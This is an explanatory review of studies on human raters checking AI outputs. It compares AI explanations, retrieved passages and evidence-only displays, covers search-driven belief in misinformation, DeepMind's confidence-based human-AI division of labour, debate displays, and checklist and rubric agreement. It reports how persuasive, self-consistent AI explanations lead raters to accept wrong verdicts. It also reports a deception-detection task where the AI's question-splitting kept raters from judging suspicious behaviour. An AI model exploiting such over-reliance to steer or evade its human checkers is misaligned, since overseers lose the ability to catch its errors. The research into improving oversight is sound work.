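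People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They were much faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 with passages. These averages combine claims ChatGPT got right with claims it got wrong, and the results for the two groups were very different.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
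|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. The model was GPT-3.5, which was far weaker than the models of late 2026. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, which would give readers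 fewer such clues.

Showing people both passages and an explanation was not significantly better than showing passages alone, and it took slightly longer, at 2.7 minutes per claim. Most people in this group said they relied on the passages. Explanations arguing for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but people then had to choose between two confident texts. For one false claim, ChatGPT's supporting explanation ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, while its opposing explanation ranked him fifth. A reader without the passages could not tell which ranking was correct.

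The people with passages probably didn't read all of them. Ten passages of 188 words each come to about 1,900 words, and finishing them in 2.53 minutes would mean reading more than 740 words a minute. The website showed only the first passage in full unless people clicked for more.

### How often does the assistant have to be wrong?

Whether passages or explanations give better results depends on how often the explanations are wrong. If w is the share of wrong explanations, Si and colleagues' figures give these expected accuracies:

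- With explanations: 0.87(1 − w) + 0.35w
- With passages: 0.79(1 − w) + 0.54w

Passages and explanations give equal accuracy when 0.08(1 − w) = 0.19w, so w = 0.08 / 0.27, or about 30%. Passages give higher accuracy if explanations are wrong more often than that. ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims, not far below 30%, so it makes sense that the two groups did about equally well.

Three later experiments allow the same calculation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check answers that a model had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. Participants saw the whole article, three passages from it or a model's explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people AI answers to difficult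 two-choice questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation, links to sources or both. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading problems. Some saw highlights linking an answer to facts in the question, though not to outside sources.

| Experiment | Types of help compared | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Break-even error rate |
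|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Explanation or passages | 87% or 79% | 35% or 54% | 30% |
| Irons and colleagues | Explanation or passages | 98% or 84% | 41% or 81% | 26% |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation or links | 78% or 73% | 17% or 32% | 25% |
| *HoT* | Highlights or no highlights | 84% or 79% | 55% or 72% | 25% |

In all four experiments, explanations or highlights saved time and made people more likely to accept the AI's conclusion. This did more harm when the AI was wrong than good when it was right. The break-even rates are similar, but they are rough estimates. In Si and colleagues' study, for example, the eight-point advantage of explanations when ChatGPT was right comes from two groups of 16 people and could be due to chance.

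The calculation also assumes that how people react to right and wrong explanations would stay the same if the error rate changed, which might not be true. Raters who learn that an assistant is nearly always right may stop checking, and a better model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. The calculation also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, which may not suit a developer worried about rewarding errors in training.

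Suppose a better assistant is wrong only 5% of the time. On Si and colleagues' figures, raters would be right 84% of the time with its explanations and 78% with passages. Simply copying the assistant would make them right 95% of the time, so the main reason to involve a rater is to catch the assistant's mistakes. Passages would help more with this. Of the 50 claims in 1,000 that the assistant got wrong, raters would judge about 27 correctly with passages and about 18 with explanations.

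Irons and colleagues' results show that overall accuracy can hide this problem. Accuracy was 86% with the whole article, 83% with passages and 81% with explanations, and these differences could be due to chance. But the false positive rates, calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, were about 26%, 19% and 60%. The explanations may have been unusually misleading because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, although some of them still contradicted wrong answers. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that showing evidence without a verdict helped raters when the assistant was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

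In Irons and colleagues' study, the type of help made no clear difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a location. For lists and summaries, people did best with the whole article, although its lead over passages was not statistically significant. Three passages may not contain everything a summary covers. People with passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those with the whole article, perhaps because they could not find support for them.

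### When the search misses the evidence

In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. On the rest, accuracy dropped in every group that had help, especially among people who saw passages. ChatGPT's accuracy also fell, from 80% to 68%, because it wrote its explanations from the same passages. An explanation therefore can't make up for a failed search, and a reader who sees only the explanation may not realise that evidence is missing.

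Incomplete evidence also leaves people unsure what to conclude. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times. One participant found only a couple of tours in the passages, and nothing about eleven, but still judged the claim true. ChatGPT listed nine tours and said that the evidence did not support the claim. That described the passages reasonably well, but the passages could have left out two tours.

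The annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* could answer "not enough information" when they found no evidence for or against a claim. If one annotator found evidence and the others didn't, the verdict with evidence counted. This rule makes sense because people who find nothing have often missed evidence that exists. But it also lets one annotator with a poor source overrule two who searched carefully and found nothing.

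### When searching makes false news more believable

Unlike Si and colleagues' participants, the people studied in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) could try another search or end up on an unreliable website. In five experiments, Americans judged whether the main claims of popular news articles were true, usually within three days of publication. In two experiments, only some participants were told to search online first. In the other three, participants judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Professional fact-checkers supplied the reference labels.

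Searching made people more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true in all five experiments, by 6 to 11 percentage points. In the first experiment, the relative increase was about a fifth. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false or misleading changed their rating to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed the article changed their minds the other way. The effect was about as large when new participants checked the same articles months later, so a lack of early fact-checks can't be the whole explanation.

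In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% got at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Searching increased belief in false articles among people who got a substantial share of unreliable results, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. This fits the idea that unreliable results mislead people but doesn't prove it, because people chose their own search terms and those who got unreliable results may have differed in other ways.

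Search terms seem to strongly affect whether people find unreliable sites. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of this gap arose because Google returned the article itself, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 policies. Of the searches for "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned none. Reliable news sites rarely use the full phrase, so searching for it leads mostly to sites that repeat the story.

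Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 percentage points in the fifth experiment. If raters checked 100 articles, 70 of them true, that experiment's figures imply that searching would lead them to accept about ten more true articles and three more false ones. Search can therefore increase both the number of correct verdicts and the false positive rate.

### Would trained raters be misled too?

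Trained raters would probably be misled less often than Aslett and colleagues' participants, who were members of the public with written instructions but no real training. Most of the claims raters check are not about the latest viral news, and many concern subjects with plenty of reliable sources. The researchers asked participants for the best available evidence, but also told them to use a source they didn't trust if they could find nothing better. A developer could instead tell raters to leave the claim undecided in that case.

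The reference labels were also uncertain, because agreement among the fact-checkers, corrected for chance, was only 0.42. The search effect was weaker for articles that they more clearly agreed were false. In the fifth experiment, 62% of people who entered the search group dropped out, compared with 20% in the other group. Aslett and colleagues found no important differences between the people who remained in each group, but the uneven dropout makes this experiment's effect, the largest of the five, less certain.

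In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and found them less credible after searching the internet. One of Aslett and colleagues' experiments also dealt with COVID-19 but found the opposite, so the topic alone doesn't explain the difference. The search results people find may matter more.

Still, raters can easily make the same mistake as the people who pasted in headlines. If a model repeats a rumour word for word, a rater who pastes the model's sentence into a search engine may find the sites that spread it. Searching for the underlying question in neutral words should help, although Aslett and colleagues did not test this as a remedy.

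### Who actually checks?

Search can help raters only if they use it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search wherever they liked, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. 82 people used ordinary websites to check every question, and 63 used them for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

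Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy, but these questions were unusually hard to settle by searching because Yazan and colleagues had taken the wrong options from misleading search results. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. A rater may well read on a reliable page that mosquitoes kill more people than tigers do, but the question was about one individual animal.

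People who consulted other AI tools were slightly more accurate overall. The benefit was clear only when the chatbot's first answer was right, so a second AI seems to have helped people more with confirming correct answers than with catching wrong ones. People chose what to consult, so the difference in accuracy may also reflect other differences between those who used other AI tools and those who didn't.

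Kim and colleagues made checking easier by placing links directly under the AI's answer, but 189 of their 308 participants never clicked one. When people did click, they spent about twice as long on the question. When the AI was wrong, participants answered 37% of questions correctly if they clicked a link and 24% if they didn't. Most of these answers were still wrong after a click, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Several participants said an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources, so the links may have influenced even people who never opened them.

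People may check more when someone is watching. In a smaller think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues saw a click rate of 64%, compared with 26% in their online experiment. Developers could encourage checking by requiring raters to submit a link with each verdict, but a link would show only that the rater had found a source, not that the source was reliable. Aslett and colleagues required participants to paste in a link to their best evidence, and searching still made them more likely to believe false articles.

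## When an AI does the searching, what should the rater see?

Many raters never open a link, and those who search for themselves may land on the sites that spread a false claim. An AI can do the searching instead, but the developer has to decide how much of its work to show. Raters could see only the sources, or also the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares these options. Search results and quotations without the AI's conclusions helped most, but the benefit disappeared in a later round with more practised raters.

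### What the assistant does

The raters judged 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For the reference labels, three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict counted. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. Both models were far weaker than those of late 2026. The assistant worked in five steps:

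1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It picked the most relevant quotations, and software confirmed that they appeared word for word in the search results.
4. It explained what the evidence showed about each claim and gave a verdict on it.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence, which was accurate only if every claim was.

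In an illustrative report on strawberries as a source of vitamin C, the assistant quotes one page that lists the adult requirement as 40 mg a day and another that lists 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries. It concludes with 95% confidence that strawberries provide a significant part of the daily requirement. But it also quotes a page that gives a general range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams for fresh strawberries, which its reasoning leaves out. At 5 mg, 100 grams would cover only an eighth of the requirement. Raters who see only the quotations have to compare the numbers themselves and may notice the conflict, while raters who also see the reasoning can simply accept the assistant's calculation.

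### Fifty attempts at every sentence

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence. On average, about 33 of the resulting reports had the correct format. The majority verdict among these became the AI's verdict, and the share that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 21 of 33 reports had the verdict "accurate", the AI's confidence was 64%.

This measure depends on the AI being less consistent when it is wrong. An AI that makes the same mistake 33 times out of 33 has a confidence of 100%. The measure worked fairly well in this study, because the AI's accuracy rose with its confidence. People's accuracy varied less, so they did better than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident.

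Jain and colleagues used this to divide the work. They accepted the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62%, and crowdworkers without special training in fact-checking decided the remaining 280 sentences. In the first wave of the study, 475 of these crowdworkers rated sentences without the assistant, although they could search the web themselves. Each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
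|---|---|
| One crowdworker, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, majority of crowdworkers otherwise | 89.3% |

The combination was significantly more accurate than the AI alone (p = .012). The whole gain came from the 280 sentences that people decided. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the human majority on 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the full set.

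*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of earlier experiments, suggests why it helps to pick out such sentences. Combining people with an AI tended to improve results when people were better at the task and to worsen them when the AI was better. The AI was better on the full set of sentences, but people were better on these 280.

However, this division leaves many errors that people never review. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of these were among the 1,638 it decided by itself. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, the combined accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. To catch the other errors, a developer would need to use a different warning sign or send people some of the sentences the AI is confident about.

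The 1.6-point gain may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. They acknowledge this, and a range of thresholds below 74% also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone. The first wave's majority was 80.6% accurate according to the main text but 84.7% according to an appendix, and the difference is unexplained. Both figures are below the AI's accuracy.

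### Ten conditions

In the second wave, the researchers tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences that were hardest for it. They split the crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the assistant, and the other nine saw different parts of its reports, along with warnings that its information could be misleading. The results below are averages for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences, not majority verdicts.

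| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

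The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. The remaining five groups saw other combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and none was significantly more accurate overall than the group without an assistant.

A chart caption in the paper gives 69.3% instead of 67.3% for raters without an assistant, which would make the benefit of evidence four percentage points instead of six. The 67.3% figure is probably right, because it appears several times in the appendix and is close to the weighted average of the separate results (0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4).

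Only the display that combined search results with selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy (p = .023). It helped when the AI's verdict was right (p = .009) and made no significant difference when the verdict was wrong. Search results without selected quotations had no clear effect, so selecting quotations seems to have been useful. Raters may have ignored the longer, unsorted list, although they spent more time on it than on any other display.

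Showing reasoning and a verdict together helped more when the AI was right but caused serious over-reliance when it was wrong (p < .001). Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also did harm (p = .042). The drop with a verdict alone was close to statistically significant but could be due to chance.

Compared with evidence alone, showing reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. The two displays would therefore give equal accuracy if the AI were wrong about 26% of the time, close to the break-even range of 25% to 30% in the 2023 experiments comparing passages with explanations. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 sentences, so accuracy was higher with evidence alone.

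On the full set, the AI was wrong only 12.3% of the time. If raters reacted to its reports the same way there, they would be about 81% accurate when shown its reasoning and verdicts, and about 77% accurate when shown only the evidence. A developer who tested both displays on all the sentences might therefore choose the one that does worse on the sentences people have to decide. Both accuracy figures are well below the 87.7% that the AI achieved alone.

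### Why the opposing reports didn't help

One group saw two full reports without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The researchers call this a debate, although neither side could reply to the other. This group had the lowest accuracy. It was significantly less accurate than raters with evidence (p = .003), but its difference from raters without an assistant could be due to chance (p = .37).

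The opposing reports did not cause over-reliance, but they didn't help when the AI was right either. Raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display, and some may have given up on it. The assistant also had no training in arguing for a given side. The result is therefore weak evidence about debates in which models answer each other's points, but it suggests that adding an opposing argument is not enough to make a misleading report useful.

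### How strong is the case for evidence alone?

The benefit of evidence is less certain than it appears from p = .023. The researchers compared nine displays with the same unassisted group and do not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. If all nine displays had been useless and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one p-value of .023 or lower would still have been about 19%. A simple correction would require a p-value below .05/9, or about .006.

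The result would have been more convincing if the team had predicted it. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the team had results to share, Bridgers (2024) listed several of these displays, including debate and reports without verdicts, but did not say which should work best. But experiments by other groups had already suggested that passages cause less over-reliance than explanations, so the result was not a complete surprise.

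The direct comparisons between displays are also weaker than the table suggests. Raters who saw only evidence were not significantly more accurate overall than raters who also saw reasoning and verdicts. The difference is clearest in the sentences the AI got wrong, where the harm from reasoning and verdicts remains statistically significant after a correction for nine comparisons. So the case for hiding the AI's conclusions from raters is stronger than the case that quotations make raters more accurate.

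The finding that evidence did no harm is also uncertain. Accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.5% to 64.0%. If this estimate was about as uncertain as those for the other displays, the true effect could range from a loss of about six points to a gain of about ten.

The assistant may also have reached a wrong verdict from good sources, and raters who saw only the sources could then reach the right one. The researchers recognise this limitation. They did not separately test cases in which the quotations themselves were misleading, where evidence without a verdict would be most likely to do harm.

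The results also give accuracy but not separate false positive rates, so they don't show whether evidence helped raters catch false sentences or mainly reassured them about true ones.

### Money and time

The researchers repeated three of the conditions, this time offering an extra hour's pay to raters who got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Among raters without an assistant, overall accuracy hardly changed (68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without), but accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%. That increase was only just statistically significant (p = .049).

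The bonus did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted raters (p < .001), while evidence again did no detectable harm. Raters with evidence scored 72.4% overall, 3.5 points more than unassisted raters with a bonus, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .35). The bonus experiments with the assistant also took place a week after the one without it.

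Reading the assistant's output took time, so raters were slower with every display than without an assistant. Search results alone slowed them most. Quotations also added a lot of time, perhaps because raters visited the linked pages to check them. Irons and colleagues found that passages saved time. People averaged 33 seconds per correct judgement with passages and 25 with explanations, compared with 46 with the whole article. But their participants got passages instead of the article, while DeepMind's raters could read the assistant's material in addition to doing their own research.

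### What happened as raters gained practice

The second wave did not produce enough ratings per sentence for reliable majority verdicts, so the researchers ran a follow-up in which 264 people rated sentences with search results and quotations. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and the majority was right on 84.5%. Combining these majority verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave the study's best accuracy, 91.3%.

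In the final wave, about 470 people per condition rated sentences with one of three displays or without an assistant. The table compares the combined accuracy in each wave. People decided the same 280 sentences by majority vote.

| Wave | What raters saw | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | No assistant | 89.3% |
| Follow-up | Search results and quotations | 91.3% |
| Final | No assistant | 90.3% |
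| Final | Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Final | The same with reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Final | The same with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Jain and colleagues report that the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% was statistically significant (p = .001) and conclude that evidence improved the combination. But the two figures come from different waves. The follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before, and it had no unassisted group. Its raters may have done better because of the evidence, their greater experience, or both.

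The final wave suggests that experience explains much of the rise. Without an assistant, the combination reached 90.3%, halfway from 89.3% to 91.3%. Evidence added only 0.2 points more, or about four of the 1,918 sentences. The final wave had fewer ratings per sentence, 3.6 on average, which makes majority verdicts less reliable. With as many ratings as in the follow-up, unassisted raters would probably have come even closer to 91.3%.

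Individual ratings support the same conclusion. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the final wave, only one point below the 75.1% for raters with evidence in the follow-up. Practice may not explain all of the improvement, because better or more motivated raters may have been more likely to return. Some had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams.

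These more accurate raters did worse overall with the fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Their individual accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 74.1% without an assistant (p = .004). The same display without the confidence score had no significant effect, nor did evidence alone.

The division of labour held up better than the assistant did. Even in the final wave, people were more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences, whichever display they saw, and every combination in the table beat the AI's 87.7%. But the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same throughout and only the ratings were new, so these results are not independent confirmations. A developer who uses such an assistant would also need to retest it as raters improve, alongside an unassisted group.

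### Can evidence make an explanation safe?

Another way to limit over-reliance is to show raters the AI's explanation but keep the evidence easy to open. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 crowdworkers. Each saw eight claims with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two source documents that opened on the same page with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and the third got no explanation. The AI was Qwen2.5-14B, a small model far behind those of late 2026, and the researchers chose the claims so that half of its verdicts were wrong.

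Explanations did not make people significantly more likely to rely on a wrong verdict. People relied on wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of its certainty and 36% with neither. Every group saw a verdict and a confidence score, so the experiment measured how much harm an explanation adds but couldn't measure the harm done by the verdict itself. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict with DeepMind's, although they seem to.

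The task was also different. People chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and didn't have to say whether the claim was true. Someone who was unsure could always choose more research, while DeepMind counted undecided raters as wrong.

People read the evidence when it was this easy to reach. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any, but most participants in the online experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked a link to an outside source. Explanations reduced reading. Without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. A rater who stops after a convincing explanation may miss the document that contradicts it.

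Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Many participants wanted to know where the evidence came from, and some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. DeepMind's raters could see the web address of each quotation, which at least lets a rater tell a health service's page from an advertisement.

Explanations can also increase people's trust in the AI. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read explanations rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people with passages and 4.1 for people with the full article. Yet they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the others trusted the passages or the article. Irons and colleagues relate this to earlier research on automation, in which people usually benefited when a machine gathered information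 but became worse at noticing errors when it also recommended a decision.

### The division of labour with a newer model

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, though it is not fully independent because Jain led this project too. More than 420 crowdworkers and GPT-5-mini answered questions from nine datasets covering factual knowledge, reasoning, long texts and deception. The researchers chose the confidence thresholds using 40% of the questions and measured accuracy on the rest, which avoids the problem with DeepMind's threshold.

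The best combination was right on 69.3% of the questions and the AI alone on 68.9%, a difference of about four questions out of 952. The study was much too small to detect such a difference reliably. On FACTS Search, a set of questions that usually require looking things up, the combination raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. That is about the same gain as in the DeepMind study, but it comes from three questions out of 180.

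On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and the human majority was right, so assigning each question to whichever would get it right would have raised accuracy further, to almost 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions should go to the humans. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the AI was right 98.3% of the time and the human majority 81.7%. The researchers left these questions out of the combination because there was so little to improve. On simple facts, newer models may make few errors for ordinary crowdworkers to correct, and those will be hard to find if the model assigns them high confidence.

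For the questions on which the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People improved by 17 points when the AI was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. They mostly gained by adopting the AI's correct answers and did no worse on its mistakes than they would have alone, although the researchers see the difference in gains as a sign of over-reliance. People also tended to favour the first answer, even when the second was right. The study did not test showing evidence without a verdict.

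In another condition, the AI split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. On 20 difficult questions from FACTS Search, the majority answer was right on 11, compared with 9 for people working alone and 6 for the AI. But on 17 questions about whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive, people working alone got 9 right, and people answering the smaller questions got none. The model had divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, so people answered questions about gardening and never got to say whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

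## Do checklists make ratings more accurate or only more alike?

Most checklist questions have yes-or-no answers. Splitting a judgement into such questions can go wrong, as it did with the questions about gardening. Raters often agree more when they share a checklist, but it is much less clear that they are right more often, because few researchers have compared their verdicts with reference labels.

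### From separate answers to one score

Suppose a rater uses a list of five items to compare the shop owner's rounding programs.

| Item | Program A | Program B | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds exact halves up | No | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| Rounds all other prices correctly | Yes | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Returns a whole number | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Has a comment in the code | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
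| Comes with an explanation | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |

A common way to combine the answers, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also uses, is to divide the weight of the satisfied items by the total weight:

score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of item k and sₖ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With equal weights, Program A wins by 4/5 to 3/5, or 80% to 60%. With the unequal weights, Program B wins by 8/10 to 6/10. The rater gave the same answers both times, so whoever set the weights decided the winner. The two items that both programs satisfy don't affect the order. Program B wins whenever correct halves count for more than the comment and the explanation together.

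Researchers often call a weighted checklist a rubric. Some rubrics subtract points for faults, and others set a minimum. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of medical answers with 30 items per case, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. A developer could also make one item compulsory, so that points from other items could not make up for failing it.

An expert, the rater or a model can write a checklist. If raters write their own, they may disagree about what to check before they judge any output. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote rubrics for business cases, working from the same case and the same model solution. Their rubrics had 10.7 items on average, and two experts' rubrics for the same case differed in length by an average of 3.6 items. On one case, the experts' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. A shared checklist removes this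 source of disagreement even if the checklist is bad.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of passes at random. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means full agreement. Suppose two raters each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 80. By chance, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so pₑ is 0.68 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

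Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly all the answers are the same. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), annotators sorted test questions into two categories. For one language, pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.25. One category was so common that they would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance. Reporting the plain percentage alongside kappa therefore helps.

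Neither number measures whether the raters are right. Suppose two raters check whether ten programs round halves correctly, without running them. Five programs use Python's `round`, as Program A does, and five add 0.5 and drop the fraction, as Program B does. Both raters pass the first five because `round` looks like a direct translation of the request, and reject the others because the 0.5 looks like a mistake. Their kappa is 1 and all ten verdicts are wrong. A third rater who ran the programs would get every verdict right and lower the agreement. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of marking students' work, notes that adding an AI rater more accurate than the human raters would also lower agreement.

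Separate questions can make people's ratings more consistent without changing how systems rank. Sparrow's raters agreed more when they judged specific rules than when they answered one general question about harm. In *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation* (2024), people scored summaries of scientific papers either directly or through separate questions. The scores from separate questions varied less, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of 0.26 compared with 0.40, but both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

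Checklists don't necessarily even make ratings more consistent. The human markers in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* often agreed more on a student's overall performance than on the individual criteria.

### Checklists written by a model

A fixed list of general questions suits some requests badly, and hiring experts to write a new list for every request is too expensive. *TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) presents TICK, a method in which a model writes the list instead. The model is given a user's instruction and writes two to eight yes-or-no questions, where "yes" means that the response meets a requirement. For a 250-word recommendation letter, one question might be whether the letter is about that long.

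Cook and colleagues mainly used these checklists with AI judges, but they also gave them to people who were scoring models' answers. Agreement between people rose from 0.194 without a checklist to 0.256 with one. The raters still disagreed a lot, and the figures measure only agreement, not accuracy.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) found less consistent benefits. Its raters were eight AI models, all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The models chose the better answer in 885 pairs and scored another 250 answers from 1 to 5. The researchers used human verdicts as the reference. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, one based on TICK's prompt. Each model first judged every case ten times without a checklist. The researchers then tried adding a checklist only in cases where those ten verdicts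 varied.

This selective use of checklists brought a statistically significant improvement in comparisons for 20 of the 48 combinations of model and checklist method, but none in scores. Six of the eight models did worst without a checklist when they compared answers, so the checklists had some value there. But no method of writing them was always best.

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed items one at a time to see which ones brought a small model's scores closer to people's. In the checklists that had moved the scores further away, about 40% of the items reduced agreement, though usually not by much. The researchers read a sample of these items and considered more than 85% usable, and most of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written for the same task. A sensible question can make a model agree less with human scores, perhaps because the people scoring did not consider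 it. The three experts who supplied the 1-to-5 scores did not agree closely with one another either. Their scores had correlations of 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

### Physicians applying the same criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is one of the largest collections of expert-written rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and that an answer either meets it or doesn't. An AI usually applies the criteria. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, objects that the physicians gave no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another. This matters because the weights can decide which answer wins, as with the rounding programs.

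To check the AI's grading, OpenAI had physicians apply 34 of the more general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had exactly two physicians, so they agreed about 77.5% of the time. They answered "met" in 77% of judgements, which gives a chance agreement of 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65 and a kappa of roughly 0.36. Although they were experts answering specific yes-or-no questions, their agreement beyond chance was about as low as in the invented example, where kappa was 0.375.

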